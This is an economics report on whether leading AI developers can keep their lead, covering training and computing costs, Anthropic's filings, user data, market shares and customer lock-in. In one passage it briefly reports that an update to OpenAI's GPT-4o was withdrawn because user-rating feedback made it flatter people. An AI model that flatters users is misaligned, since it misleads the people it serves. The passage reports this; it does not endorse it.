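The best supported explanation of why leaders pulled ahead seems to be the fixed cost of software, combined with differences in management. It accounts for the research spending and the role of in-house software, and it explains weaker catch-up instead of assuming it. But its estimated effect is modest, and slower copying may well have added to the divergence. Regulation probably matters most for weak firms in protected services.

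None of these explanations includes an advantage that compounds. In De Ridder's model, a firm's skill with software never improves. Research costs large firms less, but the model allows for growth rates that decline with size. In Aghion and colleagues' model, successful leaders eventually face stronger competitors. If an AI model helps to build a better successor, that would be a new mechanism, and the record of past divergence would not be evidence for it.

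The table shows what would have to be true for each older mechanism to keep the same AI developers in the lead, and what evidence one could observe.

| Mechanism | What must hold for lasting leadership | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower copying | Leading methods become harder to reproduce | Rivals take longer to match each new generation of leading models | Rivals match leading models in a steady or shrinking number of months |
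| Software as a fixed cost | The leader's cost per answer is well below its rivals', and they cannot buy or rent the same efficiency | Newcomers with better models fail to win customers because the leader charges less | Better models win sales quickly, or rivals reach similar running costs |
| Better management | The skill stays with the organisation when people leave | Developers with similar computing budgets keep producing models of unequal quality, in the same order | Quality follows departing staff, and companies they found soon reach the front |
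| Cheaper expansion into new products | The leader mostly meets less efficient rivals as it expands | One developer leads in most uses and its margins hold | Several equally efficient developers meet in every use and margins fall |
| Protected markets | Rules or exclusive contracts cost newcomers more than leaders | Entry falls after such a rule or contract takes effect | New developers keep entering and gaining customers despite it |

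## Testing for scale advantages in training and computing costs

In De Ridder's account of the older divergence, a firm pays a fixed sum for software and then spends less on each sale than its rivals. AI developers also pay large fixed sums for research and for training their models. These costs limit the number of developers to an extent that depends on the size of the market. They may also keep the same developers in front if few others can pay them.

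### Costs per model and costs per use

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a general-purpose model into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text, costs the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a use such as medical advice, adds a smaller fixed cost for each use. Inference, the computing that produces answers, adds a cost for every answer. Research is also a fixed cost, even when it fails.

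Korinek and Vipra cite one estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model, cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on leading models had grown about 3.09-fold a year. At that rate, a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 (130 million × 3.09³) and about $350 billion in 2030. They thought even a trillion dollars was possible by the end of the decade. The figures for future years are extrapolations, and such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

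Company accounts give a fuller figure. When Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, it disclosed that it had spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on computing for research and training in six months. That is more than the trend estimate for a leading model, presumably because it paid for several models and many experiments.

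Recurring costs may grow. The OECD brief on AI markets notes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI can rise even as the price per token falls.

### How many developers a market can support

An invented developer spends $12 billion a year on research and training, and $60 a year on the computing that each subscriber uses.

average cost = $60 + ($12 billion ÷ number of subscribers)

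| Subscribers | Fixed cost per subscriber | Average cost per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $240 | $300 |
| 100 million | $120 | $180 |
| 200 million | $60 | $120 |
| 400 million | $30 | $90 |
| 800 million | $15 | $75 |

Scale protects large developers from small ones much more than it protects them from each other. Growing from 50 million to 100 million subscribers lowers a developer's cost per subscriber by $120, but growing from 400 million to 800 million lowers it by only $15. By De Ridder's undercutting rule, a developer with 400 million subscribers needs a product 20% better to beat one with 800 million (90 ÷ 75), while a developer with 50 million needs a product four times as good.

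Each developer has to cover its fixed cost from what remains of its sales after serving costs. If all developers are the same size,

number of developers = market sales × (1 − 1 ÷ markup) ÷ fixed cost

In a market with $120 billion of sales and a markup of 2, developers have $60 billion left after serving costs, enough to support five of them. If competition pushes the markup down to 1.5, the market can support three, and at 1.2 only one. When fixed costs are high, a market can't sustain both many developers and very low prices unless investors keep covering the losses.

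Markups also tend to fall as more firms compete. In a standard textbook model, customers spend a fixed total and *n* equal firms each keep a fraction 1/*n* of their sales after serving costs. This gives

number of developers = √(market sales ÷ fixed cost)

The $120 billion market then supports three developers (√10 is about 3.2). A market four times as large supports only six, and if fixed costs also quadruple, the number stays at three. Developers choose their own research budgets, so if they respond to a larger market by training larger models, growth may make no room for newcomers at the frontier, though developers that follow behind it can spend much less.

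### Korinek and Vipra's forecast and the record since

Korinek and Vipra made the same argument in November 2024 without the arithmetic. As leading models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. They saw this as a growing push towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. But the market was also growing, and they left open whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

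They expected three inputs to favour the leaders. Computing power was scarce, and nearly all of it ran on Nvidia's chips. Good training text was running out, and publishers were closing their sites to AI companies (79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers). This favoured companies with their own data, such as Google with YouTube. Researchers wanted to work where the computing power was, so a new developer had to pay a premium to hire them away. The three inputs are linked. For example, developers can make up for a shortage of text by generating synthetic training data, but this raises their computing costs.

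Korinek and Vipra also expected large economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday. A developer that sells only a coding model has to recover its training costs from coding alone. They also cite user data, customers' reluctance to switch, and AI that speeds up research, but these mechanisms need separate tests.

Far more AI developers have entered the market than left it since 2023. In their first draft, in September 2023, they described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a significant lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. One of them was Elon Musk's xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and the number of models on offer had risen from 22 to 453.

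Most of the 47 are surely well behind the best, so the count is weak evidence of how many developers can afford to compete at the frontier. There was also some consolidation. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in those deals. They forecast a tendency, which two years of entry do not refute. But in the most important case, that of a well-funded newcomer, the leaders' hold on computing, data and talent did not prevent entry.

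Anthropic's accounts provide some evidence of scale advantages in computing costs. In the third quarter of 2026, its computing and infrastructure costs were about $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). These costs were 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, while revenue was 12.3 times as high, so they must have been about 149% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Economies of scale would produce this kind of fall. However, this is only one company, and part of its growth may have come at the expense of rivals whose average costs rose as a result.

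### Spending on computing power

The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD brief gives a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. West (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend about $700 billion over the full year, which would require an average of about $190 billion in each remaining quarter. Their total is higher than the OECD's for five firms, probably because companies kept raising their plans.

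The data centres bought with these sums also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and they last for several generations of models, so the sums are not the price of becoming an AI developer. Google and Amazon also rent computing power to other companies, and Anthropic has relied on renting it. Capital spending is therefore a poor guide to each developer's share of computing power, which developers seldom publish. A proper estimate would have to count rented chips under the developer that uses them and separate training from serving customers.

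Anthropic's contracts show how much computing one developer expects to need. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*). Estimates of its computing plans based on the first version of its filing range from $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to about $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), presumably because they include different contracts. Two developers' commitments can be meaningfully compared only if both totals cover the same things.

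Long contracts also make computing a fixed cost. A developer that rents chips by the month can rent fewer when customers leave, but one that has signed up for years must keep paying. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand holds, the contracts give Anthropic cheaper computing than it can get at short notice. If demand falls, it will have idle chips and a reason to accept any price above the cost of electricity.

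An advantage in computing power gives a developer a limited lead in time. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used for leading models had grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer with half the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level in about six months (ln 2 ÷ ln 4.1 = 0.49 years). If computing were all that mattered, a developer with twice its rival's computing power would stay about six months ahead for as long as the ratio stayed at two. The lead would grow only if the leader's computing power kept growing faster than its rivals'.

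### Why an operating loss says little about the markup

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs it much more than computing under long contracts, and also about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, it made $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

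The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes, debt that turns into shares. The notes became more expensive for the company because its shares had risen in value.

These figures don't determine the markup. Fernald and colleagues' identity links the markup to the profit rate, which for Anthropic was about −3%, and to the ratio of average to marginal cost. That loss is consistent with a markup of 1.2 if average cost is 1.24 times marginal cost, or with a markup of 5 if average cost is 5.17 times marginal cost.

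In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $16.4 billion, and the computing that served customers cost less than $3 billion. If no other cost rose with use, its prices were more than five times its marginal cost. This rough estimate is probably too high, since selling to more customers also raises other costs, such as support. More importantly, once a developer has filled the capacity it holds under long contracts, it serves additional use with more expensive short-term capacity, so its marginal cost is higher than its average cost of serving. Even so, the markup was probably large when the company was close to breaking even.

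The timing of training spending also affects reported profit. Suppose a developer trains a model for $5 billion. The next year the model brings in $15 billion and costs $3 billion to run, while the developer spends $14 billion on a successor. The developer reports a loss of $2 billion that year, although the model earned $12 billion on an investment of $5 billion. If customers would leave as soon as a rival released a better model, the $14 billion is a cost of staying in business rather than an investment in growth, and the developer can't count the $12 billion as profit.

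### Entry, shakeout and concentration

Today's crowded market could still become concentrated. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, model an industry that begins with a new technology. Firms enter small, with high unit costs. Each has some chance per year of a breakthrough that makes it large, either by cutting its unit cost or by giving it a star product. A small firm will put up with losses while the hope of becoming large is worth more than they cost. For a lone small firm facing established large ones,

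value of staying = (yearly profit + chance of breakthrough × value of a large firm) ÷ (interest rate + chance of breakthrough)

Suppose a firm loses $1 billion a year, has a 10% yearly chance of a breakthrough that would make it large, and faces an interest rate of 5%. If a large firm is worth $20 billion, staying in the market is worth (−1 + 2) ÷ 0.15, or about $6.7 billion. If several rivals have already grown large and being large is now worth only $8 billion, staying is worth about −$1.3 billion, so the firm leaves even though its losses and its chance of a breakthrough haven't changed. Many entrants and heavy losses are therefore normal in this model before a shakeout, and they aren't evidence that the industry will remain competitive.

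The larger the cost difference between large and small firms, the sharper the shakeout. When the difference is very large, firms enter almost entirely for the chance to become one of the few large survivors, and most leave at once when those survivors emerge. The industry ends about as concentrated as it began if the difference is slight.

Beraja and Buera used a database of venture-funded firms to compare 155 digital and AI industries with American carmaking, which had about two decades of intense entry before its shakeout. In nearly all the digital industries, the number of firms had peaked only in recent years. In the median digital industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th. For cars, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked. They conclude that governments can wait longer to intervene in most digital and AI industries than in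 carmaking, while promising to support small rivals if the industry becomes too concentrated. When firms mainly compete for a future prize, a credible promise to protect competition later is enough to attract entrants now.

The comparison of 40 with 33 is weak. The car data omit many small manufacturers, so the true ratio for cars was probably higher. The digital data group companies by number of employees, and the top group runs from 251 to 10,000. They also leave out companies without venture funding, so they can't include Google's AI business as such. The "machine learning" category covers mostly firms that never trained a general-purpose model.

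The advice to wait has conditions. A government that might break its promise once the industry has concentrated, because the subsidies are expensive, has to start supporting small firms earlier. If a large firm can block its rivals and competition law can't stop it, the government has to be ready to act as soon as the first firm becomes large. The OECD brief warns that acting late could let concentration become entrenched, while acting early may hamper innovation. The disagreement is mainly about whether governments could undo concentration.

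Beraja and Buera consider only cases in which large firms never leave the market. This restriction matters more for the prediction about AI developers than their policy advice does. Their model gives a reason to expect few developers in the end, but they assume that the winners stay.

### What a financial bust would change

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroads are a strong precedent. By the early 1900s, after decades of booms and busts, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railroad mileage, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

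Fixed costs help explain why busts concentrate an industry. A railroad that has already laid its track gains from any fare above the cost of running the train, so in a slump fares fall too low to repay the debt on the track. Whoever still has money can then buy the track cheaply. AI developers with long computing contracts could end up in the railroad's position.

Wheeler's argument holds only if the largest firms have money when others do not. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have paid for much of their investment out of profits, as Fortune (2026) describes, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors. But the difference is shrinking. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at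 the end of September 2026, enough to survive a long slump if most of its commitments fall due later.

AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026. Hernandez (2026), in *Everyone’s Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting*, puts one week's losses at $2.5 trillion. Lower share prices make raising money more expensive, but they are not a bust in Wheeler's sense, which would require developers to run out of money and sell.

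Hernandez compares the present to the fall of BlackBerry and Palm, which dominated early smartphones until Apple arrived, and expects the big technology companies to absorb AI. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, instead compares it to the collapse in fibre-optic networks after the late 1990s, and thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could end up with the cheap assets. If Hernandez is right, the market would become more concentrated, and two of today's leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, might lose their independence. A bust could therefore increase concentration while contradicting the prediction that the same developers will stay on top.

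### High fixed costs with and without high profits

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in how interchangeable AI models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Money needed | Developers at the front | Who gains most besides chip and computing suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Many | Makers of applications |
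| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | Few | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Little | Different ones in each field | Firms with special data and ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A great deal | Few | The leading developers |

Two of these markets have high fixed costs and few developers, but Gahntz expects the leading developers to earn oligopoly profits only in Big AI. In Brent Crude AI, named after a standard grade of oil, a handful of very large companies sell nearly the same product. Their high costs keep outsiders away, but none of them can charge much more than the others.

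The present evidence is mixed. Egan and colleagues' finding that consumers see AI services as increasingly close substitutes fits Brent Crude AI. The wide gap between Anthropic's revenue and its cost of serving customers fits Big AI better, but a shortage of computing power could also produce it. When every supplier is short of capacity, none can take its rivals' customers, so prices can stay well above cost even for identical products. If margins hold up after computing becomes plentiful, customers are probably paying for better models, whereas a collapse in margins would mean they had been paying for scarce chips.

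The leaders in either market may also change. A developer must pay for a new training run with each generation of models, whatever it spent on the last one. Its data centres, contracts and staff carry over, which gives it some advantage over a newcomer, though xAI overcame that advantage in under two years. Among developers that can afford the next run, spending the most does not guarantee the best model, so a few companies could share the market for a long time while the lead passes between them.

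## Testing for advantages from user data and customer loyalty

Fixed costs limit how many AI developers a market can support, but they do not determine which ones stay. A leader could keep its place because data from its users improves its product, or because customers find it inconvenient to leave. A rival cannot easily match either advantage with a larger training run.

### How user data could protect a leader

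More users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. This loop protects a leader only if additional data keep improving the product after the leader already has a great deal, rivals cannot buy or generate a substitute for the data, and users notice the difference in quality.

Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright's *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023) models this kind of competition and separates learning across users from learning within one user. A map app that learns about a traffic jam from some drivers' phones gets better for every driver, including new users, whereas a phone keyboard that learns one person's spelling gets better only for that person. Learning across users therefore helps a leader win new customers, while learning within one user mainly makes existing customers reluctant to leave.

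How much a leader gains depends on the shape of the learning curve. A simple invented curve is

quality = users ÷ (users + k)

where k is the number of users at which the product reaches half its possible quality.

| Users | Quality if k is 10 million | Quality if k is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50% | 1% |
| 100 million | 91% | 9% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 50% |

If k is 10 million, a leader with a billion users has a product only 9% better than that of a rival with 100 million, and more user data would barely improve the leader's product. If k is a billion, the leader's product is more than five times as good with the same user counts. We can therefore infer very little about a leader's data advantage from its user count alone.

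### Evidence from web search

Search engines are the best-measured comparison, because they record which links people click and use those clicks to rank results. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine that has since closed, in which the algorithm stayed fixed while the amount of data on past searches varied. With enough data, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. The remaining difference came from less popular searches, for which a small engine has few past clicks. One product can therefore fit both columns of the table, with common searches on the left and rare ones on the right.

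Old data seem to matter less. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied search engines that changed how long they kept their logs under pressure from regulators, and found little evidence that shorter storage made searches less accurate. But an engine that deletes last year's clicks still collects this year's, so the result is better evidence about the value of keeping old data than about the value of having many users.

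Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether users notice the difference in quality. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* they ran a field experiment with American desktop users:

- Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised the market share of Bing, Microsoft's engine, by only 1.1 percentage points.
- Of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it.
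- When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many did not change it back.

In their model, correcting users' beliefs about quality and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 points. They also estimated from Microsoft's records that Google's click data would improve Bing only slightly. People who accept money to try Bing may be more open to it than others, so 33% is probably too high for Google users in general. Even so, habit and mistaken beliefs seem to explain more of Google's position than its data do.

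### Usage data in training language models

The case for a data loop is weaker for language models, mainly because developers have found substitutes for user data. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers and to rank answers to about 33,000 prompts. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A rival with no users could pay for that much feedback. Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems and coding tests, which don't require users either.

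Data can be hard to buy. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), they are difficult to standardise, which makes them harder for markets to price than ordinary inputs. A developer can hire people to rank answers, but would struggle to buy a record of how millions of people use an assistant at work.

The best evidence for a feedback loop from user data comes from a narrow product. In 2025 the coding tool Cursor described how it retrained its autocomplete model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. Cursor handled more than 400 million autocomplete requests a day and needed about two hours to collect the data for each training step. A rival with 1% of that traffic would need more than eight days to collect as much. This advantage depends on every user giving a clear verdict within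 seconds, which doesn't happen with work such as a legal memo.

User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI said a new training signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so some of their highest-paying customers contribute little to the loop. Consumers contribute more, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking them to let it train on their chats, which suggests it expected to benefit.

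OpenAI has had the largest consumer base since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If usage data were decisive, its lead in quality should have grown. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that other developers began to take turns at the top of the quality rankings in 2024. Usage data may still have helped OpenAI, since its rivals might have been further behind without their own spending, but the effect was too weak to outweigh everything else.

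### Whether the best model wins most of the sales

A lead in quality could still produce lasting sales if the market is winner-take-most. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two sources of data on how businesses buy access to models. OpenRouter provided broad coverage, and Microsoft's Azure cloud provided records of individual firms.

In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on a combined index of test results, while the best model scored above 0.7. In a winner-take-most market, buyers would instead concentrate on the best model. Programmers paid for high-scoring models, but people translating text mostly chose weaker, cheaper ones. Users may well notice the difference between the best model and the next and still decide that the better one isn't worth the price.

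Leadership also changed often. None of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in the year. Some of this turnover came from developers replacing their own models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Measuring how long a model stays on top therefore overstates how often developers lose customers.

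The price of matching GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores. But closed models kept their launch prices for most of the time they were on sale. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Developers of closed models seem to compete by releasing a better model at the old price.

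Comparing prices and usage across models is an unreliable way to measure pricing power because expensive models are usually better, and their quality hides the effect of their price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, makes this kind of comparison. It reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concludes that closed models keep pricing power for important work. Demirer and colleagues show that the error can be large. When they did not account for differences between models, they found that a 10% lower price went with about 5.5% more use. When they compared different companies hosting the same open-weight model, the figure doubled to about 11%.

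That estimate is cleaner but covers only customers who switch between hosts of the same model. Customers who leave Anthropic for Google have to rewrite their instructions and test everything again, so they probably respond less to price.

#### Using several models at once

On Azure, the share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. Most firms that used more than one model still put over 90% of their usage through one of them, which looks more like experimenting than splitting work between suppliers. But Azure mainly offered OpenAI's closed models at the time, so a firm using five models might have had only one supplier.

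Larger and more technical buyers behave differently. Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. On AI Gateway, a similar service from the web-hosting company Vercel, high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. But these services attract buyers who can switch easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes this point about OpenRouter, which also lacks large companies with negotiated contracts. It expects companies that have built and checked a system around one model to switch models more slowly.

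Turnover on OpenRouter is therefore close to an upper limit on turnover among business customers. A developer that cannot keep customers there may still keep them elsewhere.

### Prices and places at the frontier

The OECD's indicators cover the models on offer rather than one platform's traffic. Every month, the organisation compares models' test scores with their price per token to find the frontier, meaning the highest quality available at each price. A developer can reach it by offering the best model overall or the best model at a given price, such as ten cents.

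The OECD figures mostly point to strong competition. Many new developers have entered, eight of them are at the frontier, and places there last only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell nearly 80% in 27 months, or about 51% a year (0.2^(12/27) ≈ 0.49). Prices fell in every market segment, including coding and agents.

Some of the eight developers at the price-quality frontier got there with low prices and may not be able to build the most capable model. Not every entrant threatens the leaders, either. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 developers on OpenRouter in December 2025, 75 of which released open-weight models. The number of closed developers had stayed at 10 since April. If the OECD's newcomers are similar, entry has been easy mainly for companies that give their models away and hope to earn money another way.

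The 80% fall is also much smaller than the thousandfold fall. The thousandfold figure tracks the cheapest model that can match GPT-4, whereas the OECD index covers the market more broadly. Users who always want the newest model have saved far less than either figure suggests.

### Measuring market shares

Measures of concentration can disagree even more than measures of price. Akimitsu's indices of about 490 for developers and 5,539 for countries both count releases of leading models rather than sales, so a developer with ten unused models counts ten times as much as a developer with one widely used model.

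The two figures also cover different years, and the one for countries rests on 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. A like-for-like comparison uses the 164 models released in 2025, of which 79 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Their shares, 48.2% and 41.5%, give an index of about 4,040, compared with 490 for developers in the same year. The eightfold difference comes entirely from grouping models by country rather than by developer, so the larger figure is not evidence that two companies control the market.

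Defining the market too broadly has the opposite effect. Suppose one developer sells all the AI for coding and another sells all the AI for translation, and the two markets are equally large. Each market has an HHI of 10,000, but the combined market has an HHI of 5,000. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenRouter's data for 2025. Many categories, including programming and health, had an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation had one of nearly 8,000, but the HHI for all uses together was much lower. So a buyer with one kind of task may have fewer serious suppliers than the overall index implies.

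*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four possible units for measuring market share, each of which misses something: revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic.

| Unit | Main use | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Shows who can pay for the next model | Free use; also, private companies rarely publish it in comparable form |
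| Tokens | Shows how much text models process | Differences in price, and in how models divide text into tokens |
| Downloads | Shows interest in open-weight models | Closed models, which nobody can download, and whether anyone runs the copy |
| Web traffic | Shows consumer interest in chatbots | Phone apps, business systems and agents that never visit the site |

Thomas concludes that no available data cover the whole market in comparable units. Competition lawyers normally define a market, calculate shares and then judge market power. Thomas argues that without good data on shares, these steps merge into a single analysis of competition and its effects, and calls for more survey research. For example, an authority might ask customers whether they would leave a developer that raised its price by 10%.

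#### Opposite verdicts from the same platform

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) makes the choice between tokens and revenue concrete. In November 2026, open-weight models processed 73–78% of the platform's tokens, up from 31% a year before. Closed models still took nearly three quarters of the money. Rounded, the shares are these:

| | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 75% | 25% |
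| Closed models | 25% | 75% |

Open-weight models have overtaken the leading closed ones in tokens within a year, but the closed models are still far ahead in spending. The average closed token costs about nine times as much as an open one ((75 ÷ 25) ÷ (25 ÷ 75)). An HHI calculated for the two groups would be 6,250 on either measure, so it would not show that a different group leads on each.

Tokens also vary in price. Agents reread their earlier work many times, and developers charge little for this stored text. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens on OpenRouter but 54% of spending and 21% of requests. A developer whose models many agents use can therefore gain a large share of tokens with modest sales.

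Spending is a better measure than tokens for the prediction about AI developers, because revenue helps to pay for the next model. Even so, spending on open-weight models overstates how much their developers earn, because anyone with suitable chips can host such a model and keep the customer's money. Tokens are more useful for spotting an early shift in what customers are willing to use.

#### The latest revenue shares

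The latest figures cover individual platforms, not the whole industry. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 65% of spending and 30% of tokens in July. Anthropic alone therefore adds 4,225 points (65 squared) to the concentration index for spending, more than twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, but only 900 (30 squared) to the index for tokens. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports Vercel's figures for August, when open-weight models had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending.

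| Platform and date | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | Anthropic 61%; open-weight models under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic 65% |
| Vaughan-Nichols on Vercel, August 2026 | Open-weight models 14% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Closed models nearly 75% |

Anthropic's share rose between June and July. Open-weight models more than tripled theirs between June and August, though from a very low base. On 30 November, OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). One day is too short to establish a new leader, but a forecaster who relied only on Vercel in the summer would have thought Anthropic nearly impossible to overtake.

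Platform figures can also misstate what customers pay. The "wallet share" that the data-software company Databricks publishes multiplies tokens by each developer's list price, so it ignores negotiated discounts. Dividing a developer's revenue by companies' total spending on AI does not give a reliable share either. That spending reached $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's market, according to *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. But a developer's revenue may include sales to consumers, and a total that includes both a coding tool's sales and the models the tool buys counts some money twice.

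Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes replacing the single figure with a dashboard of six indices. They cover how much market power firms have, how easily newcomers enter and grow, how much firms innovate, how often market positions change, how easily customers switch, and who can get essential inputs such as computing power. For AI developers today, entry and innovation would look healthy, while access to inputs would look poor. Aoki lets the weights vary between technologies and over time. This is sensible, but two people with the same readings can then reach different verdicts, so anyone using the dashboard for a forecast should fix the weights beforehand.

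### Defaults, bundling and personal agents

Consumer chatbots can gain or lose market share without any change in model quality. ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), while Google's Gemini gained. ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users, and *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes the market as both growing and fragmenting. These are signs of weak loyalty to the early leader. But Google can show Gemini to people who weren't looking for a chatbot, so its gain may owe as much to placement as to quality.

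The search evidence suggests that default placement matters, since many people in the Bing experiment kept whatever default they had. Google paid $26.3 billion for default positions in 2021, according to the court in the US government's case against its search business. In 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Search or Gemini.

That order does not stop a company from building an assistant into its own products. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) counts 29 Google products connected to Gemini and 18 Microsoft products connected to Copilot. Since mid-2026 the major developers have also sold personal agents that shop, book and send messages for their users. Colville fears that people will become locked into a few of them. The article is an opinion piece. Its product counts show an opportunity for lock-in, but they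 don't measure how many users would find it hard to leave.

The mechanism is still plausible, since an agent that knows a person's calendar, contacts and habits is a strong example of learning from one user's data. The OECD adds that security concerns could push companies towards bundles from the big integrated firms, because giving an outside agent access to internal systems is risky.

Fast progress does not necessarily weaken this kind of lock-in. A customer gains from switching if

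monthly benefit × months the benefit lasts > cost of moving

Suppose a rival's agent is worth $10 a month more to a customer than their current one, and switching takes five hours of their time, which they value at $20 an hour. If the rival stays ahead for a year, the customer gains $120 by switching, at a cost of $100. If the current supplier catches up after four months, the customer gains only $40 and is better off staying. Rapid turnover at the frontier can therefore make customers more loyal, because they expect their own supplier to catch up soon.

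A test for lock-in would compare developers' shares among people who chose an assistant with their shares among people who received it by default, holding quality and price constant. A large difference would show lock-in that benchmark scores cannot reveal. That lock-in would not necessarily protect the model's developer, though. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, added Anthropic's in 2025, and can change them again without users having to switch products. In that case, customers are loyal to Microsoft, and the developers compete to supply it.

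## Timing how fast rivals match the leading models

When customers dislike switching, a developer has some time to respond to a rival's better model. How long a lead lasts also depends on how quickly rivals can build a better model. Akcigit and Ates attributed the older divergence mainly to slower copying. If copying were also slowing in AI, rivals would take longer to match each new generation of leading models.

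### A common scale for test scores

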